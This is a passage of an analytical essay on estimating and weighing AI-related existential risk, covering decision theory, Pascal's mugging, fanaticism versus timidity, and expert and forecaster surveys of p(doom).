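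The small effect of any one person's choice is a good reply to the objection that the probability is undefined. Someone who can move the risk only from 20% to 20.01%, like a citizen deciding whether to sign a petition, can report 20% without predicting what he will do.

But the reply doesn't cover everyone. When A's president is 2/3 confident in B, her choice changes the risk by about 19 points. A person may also be able to raise a risk far more than she can lower it. For example, a laboratory technician may be able to do little to prevent an epidemic but a great deal to start one. Another participant in the discussion observed that if AI companies use their most capable systems internally, out of public view, fewer people will be able to affect the risk.

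A small effect also isn't a reason to ignore one's conduct when deciding what to do. By the arithmetic Gowers used, reducing the chance that everyone dies by 0.01 percentage points would save about 800,000 lives on average.

The effect of a single vote can be much smaller than that, but it can still be estimated. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used forecasts made a week before the 2008 US presidential election to estimate the chance that one vote would decide it. The chance was about 1 in 60 million for an average voter, and about 1 in 10 million for a voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado.

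To estimate the probability that one vote would be decisive, they multiplied the probability that the voter's state would be necessary for victory in the electoral college by the probability that the state would be tied in that case. Suppose forecasters expect a candidate to get 51% of a state's two million votes, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the possible results follow a normal curve, the probability of an exact tie is about 1 in 114,000. If there is also a 1% chance that the national result will depend on that state, a vote there has about a 1 in 11 million chance of being decisive.

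This calculation doesn't require a past tie, because the forecast covers every possible result, including a tie. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) uses voting to show that statistical models can help estimate the chances of events that have never happened.

Toby Ord gives a simpler argument in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). He assumes that the probabilities of the possible vote shares rise to a single peak and then fall. In an election with *n* voters and a single count, the chance of being decisive then can't be much lower than 1 in *n*, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. Suppose the peak is on the favorite's side and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. A tie is at least as likely as any particular result in which the underdog wins. There are about *n*/2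 such results, so the chance of a tie is at least 0.1 divided by *n*/2, or 1 in 5*n*.

A voter who gives her candidate a 60% chance of winning can therefore keep that figure whether or not she votes. She can also estimate how much her vote changes the risk of catastrophe. If her candidate would sign the treaty that cuts the risk from 20% to 2%, and the opponent would not, a vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election lowers the risk by three in a billion. That is less than 1/30,000 of 0.01 percentage points.

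### Groups and similar people

Others in the 2026 discussion thought that this way of counting misses the effect people have as a group. One argued that "we" can change the risk a great deal, and since "we" are just many individuals, each person makes a difference as part of the group. The critics of p(doom) had said much the same, that whenever people act, they act collectively.

Small effects add up, so a million supporters who stay at home may lose their candidate an election even if no single one of them would have changed the result. When a parliament or a company's board decides as a body, it should compare the risks under its own options. But a member who can't decide for the body doesn't have those options. If she can persuade other members, that influence is already part of her own effect on the risk.

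The argument from similar people doesn't require a voter to influence anyone. Suppose she has a million like-minded fellow citizens, and learning that she will vote would raise her credence that each of them will vote by one percentage point. The number of them she expects to vote would then rise by 10,000. If her own vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive, those 10,000 votes together have a chance of roughly 1 in 6,000. A very weak correlation can therefore matter far more than the direct effect of her vote.

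But supporters of the other candidate may reason as she does about whether voting is worth the trouble. If her decision to vote is evidence of 10,000 extra votes on each side, those votes give her candidate no advantage.

In the assurance game nothing cancels, because both states benefit if both pause. Suppose A's president thinks B is 60% likely to pause if she pauses and 30% likely if she races, though neither choice influences the other. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she will pause, because pausing has an expected value of 4 × 0.6, or 2.4, and racing has an expected value of (3 × 0.3) + (2 × 0.7), or 2.3. If she is a causal decision theorist, she will race, because pausing is better only if her overall credence that B will pause is above 2/3, and that credence is between 30% and 60% whatever she expects to do herself. The correlation makes the two theories disagree, as they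 do in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't make the risk undefined.

Two participants in the discussion considered how strong such correlations are, though neither had a measurement. One thought that almost no two decision procedures are correlated in this way. The other replied that most of them have a common origin, through evolution or because similar people designed them. The first found this interesting, but suspected that the correlation shrinks exponentially as the procedures become less alike.

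One of Aumann's examples suggests that the correlation is often weaker for the person deciding than for someone watching her. An outsider knows that two players went to the same business school but doesn't know what it teaches. He expects them to act alike, so he would learn a lot about one from seeing what the other does. Each player knows what the school taught, so she can use that to predict the other before she decides, and may then learn nothing more from her own choice. The same applies to A's president if she and B's leader have read the same strategists. Her choice is further evidence about B only if they also share some habit of thought that she can't detect in herself until she decides.

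## How should a tiny reduction in risk be weighed against an enormous loss?

A vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an election can be worth casting if the result matters to enough people. Many arguments for reducing the risk of human extinction likewise multiply a small probability by a large value. If an act lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, and the catastrophe would destroy something of value V, the expected value of the act is Δp × V minus its cost. When V is large enough, the product is enormous even if Δp is almost zero.

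The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It concerns existential risks, which threaten to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on when the person lives or whether she exists already. He then estimates how many lives are at stake:

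- If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there could be 10¹⁸ more years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each.
- If our descendants spread through the reachable universe and most minds run on computers, there could be 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives.

On the first estimate, lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point (a Δp of 10⁻⁸) saves 100 million lives on average. For the second, Bostrom supposes that the estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, and considers a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The product is

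10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

One might argue, Bostrom writes, that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion people for certain. He values a tiny reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. This figure is ten billion times too low by mistake, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion.

### How many lives are really at stake?

Bostrom's figures count lives that could exist, but extinction this century prevents only the lives that would otherwise have followed. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity would then last about five more centuries on average. If ten billion people live in each, V is about 50 billion lives, and a Δp of 10⁻⁸ saves 500 lives in expectation, instead of the 100 million that Bostrom's figures imply.

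So V is astronomical only if the risk falls a long way and stays low. People who think that the present is very dangerous and the future very large therefore tend to accept the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that humanity will be safe once it gets through a few risky centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad (2025) argues in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that the most optimistic versions require that the risk is now perhaps 10 to 20% a century, drops by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and stays that low for a million or a billion years.

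Defenders reply that the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely. A 1% credence in a future of 10¹⁶ lives still contributes 10¹⁴ lives to the average. Thorstad objects that 1% is generous for such a specific claim and needs an argument. Anyone can invent a scenario with huge stakes, and he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to one in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Also, if the case for a project rests on three independent claims and each gets a credence of 1%, the combined credence is one in a million.

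Thorstad is right that the defenders have to argue for their hypothesis, but its contribution to expected value isn't necessarily small just because it is unproven. Even at a probability of one in a million, a future of 10¹⁶ lives contributes 10¹⁰ expected lives, more than the number of people alive today. With 10⁵² lives, almost no ordinary degree of doubt would make the contribution small, and many people begin to distrust the reasoning at that point.

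### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) replaces the infinite reward with a finite threat. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger again.

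Yudkowsky was challenging a formal rule for assigning probabilities, under which a hypothesis becomes half as likely for each extra binary digit in the shortest computer program that describes it. Twenty extra digits make it about a million times less likely. But a short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the number of victims can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. The chance that the stranger will kill people *because* you paid him could cancel the chance that he is telling the truth, but only if the two matched almost perfectly. With so many lives involved, the slightest difference between them would outweigh everything else you care about.

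*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. The offer is worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal accepts.

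Pascal's mistake may be to name a probability before he hears the offer. Earlier, when the mugger promises only money, Pascal sensibly thinks that a large repayment is much less likely than a small one. If he had also let his credence fall in proportion to the number of days offered, the mugger could not have won by raising that number. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the argument harder to dismiss by removing the magic. Its mugger asks for a pint in a pub and relies on realistic credences that everyday acts have a minuscule chance of affecting humanity's long-term future.

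### The chance that you avert the disaster

Critics sometimes call work on AI safety a Pascal's mugging, and defenders often answer that it can't be one because p(doom) is high. In April 2026 a philosopher argued that both are wrong. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the number of people who would benefit is even larger than the odds against him. The offer is still a mugging even though the chance of hell is 50%, because the chance that giving him your wallet would change the outcome is tiny.

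The decision to hand over the wallet should depend on Δp, the probability that paying would avert the disaster, so a 50% probability of disaster is not enough reason to pay. Δp can't be larger than p(doom), because nobody can remove more risk than there is, but even when p(doom) is high, one person may not be able to reduce it much.

The same philosopher nevertheless thinks that a person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to take seriously, because the outcome is still undecided and most people are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. A message could therefore reach a leader, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of four people has a 1 in 100 chance of persuading the next, the message gets through one time in 100 million. If the leader who hears it then has a 1% chance of preventing extinction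 as a result, Δp is 10⁻¹⁰. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, that saves 0.8 lives on average, which would easily justify writing a letter but might not justify devoting a career to the problem. Δp must also include the chance that an act backfires. Many people in AI safety think that some respected projects in their field increase the danger, though they disagree about which.

The question is easier for governments and large funders, because they can reduce the risk by more. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. An insurer would not find a probability of that size strange. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the money saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson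 2020) cites a 2019 estimate that a leading malaria charity could save a child for about $3,710. So at this lower bound the malaria charity does better if only present people count. If future people count too, and V is 10¹⁶, the AI spending does better by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

Small reductions in risk add up, as votes do. If 10,000 people each decline to lower the risk by one in a million, together they may leave it a percentage point higher than it could have been.

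Safety engineers routinely deal with such odds. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practice for engine failure in simulators and decide before each takeoff what they will do if an engine stops. Astronomers search for asteroids although the chance of a planet-killing impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Cyclists wear helmets on 35-mile rides, which carry about a one-in-a-million risk of death.

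These examples show that a one-in-a-million chance can be worth acting on, but they don't support acting on a chance of 10⁻²⁰. They also don't depend on V being astronomically large. If a crash would kill 200 people, removing a one-in-a-million risk of a crash from each of 30 million flights saves 6,000 lives. The engineers can also check their probabilities against records of failures, whereas Pascal made his up.

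### Three ways out, all of them bad

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a case in which the source of the probabilities is not in doubt. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, her ticket would give her 10 to the power of 50,000 years, but it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

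Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have one of three features:

- Fanaticism, which they call recklessness. For any sure payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite payoff so large that the small chance of it is better than the sure thing.
- Timidity. In some cases a slight drop in the probability of a payoff is so bad that no increase in its size could make up for it, however strictly one defines "slight".
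- Intransitivity. Sometimes A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof uses the devil's method. If a ranking isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can compensate for each slight drop in probability. A finite number of slight drops leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If the ranking is also transitive, it is fanatical, because it places the final gamble, a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, above the certain payoff at the start.

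The same reasoning applies to losses. If a slightly smaller chance of a disaster never makes up for making it vastly worse, then some disaster is so bad that a one in 10²¹ chance of it is worse than a billion certain deaths. Timidity about losses avoids this conclusion, but implies that at some point one should accept any increase in the suffering a disaster would cause to make the disaster very slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas find that even harder to believe than timidity about gains.

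Few people find intransitive preferences appealing. If the woman prefers her original ticket to the last one, she should be willing to pay the devil a small fee to change back. He could then lead her through the same 50,000 trades and charge her again.

Wilkinson defends fanaticism, partly by arguing that the intuition against it is unreliable because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, many respondents thought that an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. These results are a good reason to distrust a vague feeling that small chances don't matter. They are a weaker reason to distrust the judgment of someone who understands the devil's last ticket perfectly and sees that it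 will almost certainly kill her.

### Putting a ceiling on value

One way to be timid is to say that the value of additional lives has an upper limit. For example, suppose that *n* additional lives have a value of

*n* / (1 + *n*/10¹⁰).

If the value of saving lives is capped at ten billion lives, a thousand lives can still count almost in full, but Bostrom's 10⁵² lives count as only ten billion. Reducing the risk of losing them by 10⁻²⁰ is then worth a ten-billionth of a life, and a mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Reducing that risk by 1 in 100,000 is still worth about 100,000 lives, so the cap doesn't rule out serious spending on safety.

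This formula has odd results near the limit. It implies that saving a trillion lives for certain is better than a 99% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. It also makes the value of helping people depend on events that have nothing to do with them. If a trillion happy people already live in a distant galaxy, saving a life on Earth has about a ten-thousandth of the value it would otherwise have. Derek Parfit raised a similar objection to theories that make our choices depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

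This can affect how our options compare, because it doesn't always shrink their value equally. In a case from Beckstead and Thomas, a huge population may or may not exist in another galaxy, whatever we do. One act would create many lives here, but only if that population exists. Another would create a trillionth as many lives, with a trillionth of the probability, and only if that population doesn't exist. Timidity implies that in some such case the first act is no better than the second, because the first adds lives when value is already near its limit.

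A ceiling is also less plausible for harm. It implies that once enough people are suffering, the suffering of another billion hardly makes things worse.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another form of timidity treats small enough probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714. Thorstad reports suggested thresholds of about 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel, and 1 in 2 quadrillion from the philosopher Bradley Monton.

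The simplest version of the rule, which ignores every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, fails because any outcome is improbable when described in enough detail. An even chance of ten happy years covers countless ways those years could go, each with a probability far below the threshold. Someone who ignored them all would see no value in the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only a gamble's best and worst extremes, whose total probability must be below the threshold. The repaired rule considers these extremes only to break ties.

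Under the repaired rule, the answer still depends on how one groups decisions. Crossing a British road without looking carries a roughly 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Under Condorcet's threshold, a person could ignore that risk each time, but if she crossed one road a day for 50 years, she would have about a 14% chance of serious injury. The same problem affects gifts to prevent catastrophe. If $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting one, and the effect is proportional, a gift of $1,000 has a 1 in 100 billion chance. Under Borel's threshold, each donor would ignore that chance, although the combined chance from a million such gifts would be well above the threshold. Monton's threshold is low enough that even a single gift would count.

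Petra Kosonen argues, according to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, that ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging without undermining the case for concentrating on the far future. This seems right for a danger that large institutions can noticeably reduce, but it would not support an argument that depends on a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

Nicholas Smith and Monton each argue for having a threshold, and Wilkinson answers both. Smith argues that because nobody can calculate with perfect precision, any sensible rule must let people treat probabilities below some small margin of error, ε, as zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need its own margin of error, which would let people ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all probabilities. Smith himself prefers a flexible margin that, in a gamble with finitely many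 outcomes, is smaller than the probability of the least likely outcome. This version is compatible with fanaticism.

Monton argues from the fact that people live only once. Taking every bet with a high expected value may pay off over millions of repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-quadrillion bet that often. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for a person's choices about her own life, but he says that in ethics countless people make such choices, so some of the long shots will succeed. This reply works only if the bets are largely independent. Everyone who tries to protect a future of 10⁵² lives is betting on the same future, so if it was never possible, all their bets fail.

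### Giving up expected value

Rejecting expected value isn't enough to avoid fanaticism, because the devil's argument doesn't depend on it. Lara Buchak's theory of risk, for example, lets a cautious person give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. It still leads to fanaticism unless value has an upper limit, because a large enough payoff can always offset the reduced weight given to its probability.

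Wilkinson's most ambitious argument relies only on a weak principle called stochastic dominance. If one option gives at least as good a chance as another of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level, it is better. Suppose a woman is choosing between a modest sure benefit and a long shot, and is very unsure how much good and bad there has been in the rest of the world, including ancient India. With the right kind of uncertainty, the long shot meets this condition for the total value of the world, so she must prefer it. But if she rejects fanaticism and also thinks that ancient India is irrelevant to her choice, she would not prefer the long shot once she knew how things had gone there, whatever she learned. She therefore knows in advance that research would change her mind.

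In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds neither this argument nor the one about distant galaxies persuasive as it stands. Each relies on a general principle that also conflicts with fanaticism, although weaker versions of the principles can still support it. Beckstead and Thomas raise another problem by showing that fanatics must value any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any finite benefit. They would therefore have to favour a preacher who might be able to deliver eternal life over any charity whose benefits are finite.

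All of these views have uncomfortable implications, but they differ mostly about extreme cases. When Δp is 1 in 100,000, a government should take the risk seriously whether it applies the moderate ceiling, Monton's threshold or ordinary expected value. The views differ when Δp is 10⁻²⁰, but anyone relying on such a small estimate should question it before choosing a theory.

### A penalty for unusual influence

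In 2007 Hanson, the proposer of futarchy, suggested that the mugger's story is improbable for a reason that has nothing to do with magic. If one person decides the fate of *N* others, only about one in *N* of the people in the story can be in that position. Before looking at any evidence, you should therefore put your chance of being that person at no more than about 1/*N*. (This treats you as a random pick from everybody, as self-sampling does.)

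The penalty cancels the size of the promise. Suppose you give the rest of the stranger's story, with its magic and its outside universe, a probability of one in a billion. Your probability that he can save *N* people if you pay is then 10⁻⁹ × 1/*N*, and the expected number of lives saved is

*N* × 10⁻⁹ × 1/*N* = 10⁻⁹.

| Lives promised | Probability after the penalty | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
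| 10²⁰ | 10⁻²⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁵² | 10⁻⁶¹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

Both factors are necessary. With the 1/*N* alone, five dollars would save one life on average, which is an excellent bargain.

The main objection, from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), is that the penalty can be too strong for any evidence to overcome. Suppose the stranger promises to save a googolplex of people (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰), then tears open the sky and shows you the machinery. You would still have to believe he was lying, because nothing a human brain could take in over a lifetime would outweigh odds of a googolplex to one against him. You would also have to reject a simple and well-tested theory of physics if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

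The penalty leads to more sensible behavior than this suggests. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger's story is true than if it is false, seeing it raises the expected number of lives saved from 10⁻⁹ to about 1, and you should pay. Yudkowsky is still uneasy about someone who hands over five dollars while almost certain that it will achieve nothing. If he saw the hole, he would conclude that his original odds were wrong. Even so, he can't find a better rule than a penalty for influence combined with one for complexity.

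For the stakes people argue about in practice, evidence can overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the 10¹¹ or so humans who have lived on Earth so far. The penalty makes the odds about 10⁶⁸ to one against being one of those humans, roughly the odds against 226 coin tosses all landing heads. Looking around an ordinary room may provide far more than enough evidence to overcome those odds, if only early humans have such experiences. This argument would fail if the universe were full of simulations of our time, because most people who saw such a room would then not be early humans.

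This calculation settles less than it seems to. You can tell that you are an early human by looking around the room, but you need separate evidence that early humans control the universe's future.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* considers such penalties the most promising way to justify refusing a mugger, but concedes that they don't remove fanaticism entirely. If the penalty grows more slowly than the stakes, some long shots will still look worth taking. Nor does a penalty apply to the dying woman's choice, because the example stipulates the probabilities on her tickets.

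### Do we live at the most influential time?

In 2019 MacAskill applied similar reasoning to whole centuries. He argued that if humanity may last a million centuries, we should start by giving ours about a one in a million chance of being the most influential. He thought the arguments that the present is especially important were too weak to raise that chance very far. Altruists might therefore do more good by investing their money for later generations, who will know more and may have better opportunities.

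Toby Ord replies that earlier centuries start out more likely to settle humanity's long-term fate, because people living then can destroy humanity or set its course in ways that later people can't undo. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a rough idea of the difference, something that has not happened in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. If humanity has lived for 2,000 centuries without settling its fate, the chance that it does so in this one starts at about 1 in 2,000. If only the 100 or so centuries since farming began are relevant, it starts at about 1 in 100.

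The present is also measurably unusual in how fast the economy grows. An economy that grows by 2% a year becomes about 10⁸⁶ times larger in 10,000 years, a factor greater than the number of atoms in the galaxies we could ever reach. Growth at the modern rate can therefore last for only a small part of a long history. That makes it more likely that our time is important, although fast growth doesn't necessarily give us control over what happens in a million years.

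MacAskill's argument gives us more reason to ask when to spend money than to ignore present risks. Whether to save money for the future depends on how this century compares with later ones, but the value of reducing a risk now depends on how much we can lower the probability of disaster (Δp) and how much would be lost (V). A century could rank a thousandth of the way down the list of centuries and still contain a disaster that a billion dollars would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing.

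## How accurately can such risks, and small changes in them, be estimated?

Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that spending a billion dollars would prevent a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. Nobody has measured that chance, and a critic could suggest a different figure. Informed people's estimates of the risk itself differ by a factor of 100 or more. An act's effect on a risk can be easier to estimate than the risk, but when the effect is tiny, it may be unclear whether the act helps or harms.

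### Estimates from 2022 to 2026

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The organizers defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

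*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. In a later project, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together on the question. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics at 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

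A much larger survey, in 2023, went to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 2,778 of them, or 15%, replied, and that their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similar was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The median was also 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI, so the result did not come from worried researchers being keener to take part. But it also means that people can arrive at 5% without giving the question much thought.

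Self-selection can greatly affect the answers in other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a similar question before the event began.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is one of the newest surveys, dating from May and June. It asked for separate estimates for a world where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and one where it can match or surpass the best humans. The table compares its results with those of earlier surveys and with the answers of 59 people at a 2026 summit on existential risk.

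| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI-caused extinction or similarly severe and permanent loss of power, with no deadline | 5% |
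| Experts, 2026 | AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 | AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The figures that circulated in September 2026 were individuals' estimates for different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed Hubinger's figure for the next decade, Hinton's 10 to 20% for extinction, and a 25% chance, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that Hubinger called the risk from current models "low" and was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. His colleague Samuel Marks warned that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years,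 but the report gives no probability from him.

The form of a question can matter more than who answers it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites an experiment in which 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The form of the question probably has less effect on experts with settled views.

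They may still share another habit that titotal describes, which is avoiding low probabilities for fear of sounding overconfident. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

### Why track records don't settle it

Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that human extinction has no past frequency. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from smaller events, and someone must judge how those events relate to extinction.

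Estimates of the risk from terrorism, for example, depend heavily on that judgment. Researchers have recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and the numbers follow a regular curve. By extending the curve to the whole human population, titotal gets a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will kill everyone in the next 50 years. But the data cover only about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers seven more. The true chance could be 1,000 times lower if the curve bends down slightly, or much higher if terrorists get new weapons.

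Forecasters' records on easier questions so far give little help in deciding whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, whose answers had become known. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI then made on four tests, while experts had given 24.6%, which is some reason to trust the experts more about AI. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

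The organizers also measured how well participants could predict each other's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. This skill might be a sign of good judgment in general, though someone can also be excellent at predicting opinions that are all wrong.

### A bet that nobody can collect

Bets don't reveal people's beliefs about extinction either. A ticket that pays £1 if humanity dies out is worthless even to someone who is sure that it will, because nobody would be left to pay her. She would sell such tickets for a penny each, so their price should be close to zero whatever traders believe. Forecasting contests have a similar defect. Forecasts can be scored only while humanity survives, so a contestant who always announces 0% will look good every time they are scored.

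Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning, but he can be paid in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who would otherwise have to borrow at 10% should accept these terms however safe he thinks the world is. Someone who thinks extinction is likely but can borrow from a bank at 3% should do that instead, since the bank can't collect after extinction either. Whether people accept such a bet therefore depends on the interest rate available to them as well as on how likely they think extinction is.

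In a thought experiment from 2026 that doesn't involve money, a genie offers to replace the real future with a spin of a wheel, which dooms humanity with probability *p* and otherwise saves it. A person's p(doom) is the *p* at which she would be equally happy to spin or refuse. This gives her credence a clear meaning, as long as a future saved by the wheel would be as good as an average future in which humanity survives without it. But she can answer only from her own opinion, so the exercise doesn't test whether that opinion is accurate.

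### When people dispute the models themselves

In 2026 a critic argued that evidence may never bring such opinions together. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% on one theory of advanced AI and 1% on another. If one person is 80% confident in the first theory and another is 20% confident in it, their overall estimates are about 40% and 11%. Given new evidence, each should multiply her odds between the theories by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. If both theories predicted everything so far equally well, the ratio is 1 and neither person should change her estimate. Another year without a catastrophe won't bring the estimates closer if both theories made such a year equally likely.

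The critic calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same value on the available evidence. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because astronomers agree on the mechanics and each observation narrows down the orbit. With AI, the same event can move people's risk estimates further apart. When a new model discovers many software flaws, for example, one camp may see a dangerous attacker and the other a tool for making software safer. A preference for simple theories won't resolve the disagreement, because which theory is simpler depends on the concepts people use to state them.

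The critic also objects to defining doom as a *permanent* loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history could show that the loss was permanent, since humanity might always recover later. The tournament avoided this problem by defining extinction as a population below 5,000 by a given date.

In reply, a defender of such probabilities imagined intelligent aliens who see a moon-sized rock heading straight for their planet. Although the planet has never suffered an impact, they can work out that they will probably die. The defender argued that ordinary facts about algorithms, economics and politics bear on theories of AI in the same way, so an ideal reasoner could learn a great deal from those facts. The critic answered that the aliens agree about how rocks move, whereas people disagree about what would cause an AI catastrophe.

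The defender seems right that a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 is rare. If each of 50 independent observations is only 10% more likely under one theory than under another, their combined likelihood ratio is more than 100 to 1. Theories of AI also make different predictions about things people can observe before any catastrophe, such as whether training that makes a model honest in tests also makes it honest elsewhere.

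The critic has a point about current practice, though. The tournament's participants predicted 45 shorter-run indicators, and those most worried about AI largely agreed with those least worried, so how the indicators turn out will do little to settle their dispute. The critic suggests that the two sides agree in advance on early signs and what they would mean, which would help whichever side is right.

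None of this shows that the two people in the example have no probabilities. One has 40% and the other has 11%.

### A vague risk with a clear difference

Two people who disagree about the level of a risk may still agree about how much an act would change it. Suppose an analyst can only place the combined risk from other sources between 10% and 30%, but has good evidence that one type of laboratory adds an independent risk of 2%. Closing the laboratories would then lower the total risk by between 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points, because the 2% matters only if nothing else causes the catastrophe first. Her estimate of Δp is therefore quite precise, even though her estimate of the level could be off by a factor of up to three.

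The reason is that most of her error affects both sides of the comparison. If p₀ and p₁ are her estimates of the risk without and with a precaution, then

Var(p₁ − p₀) = Var(p₁) + Var(p₀) − 2Cov(p₁, p₀),

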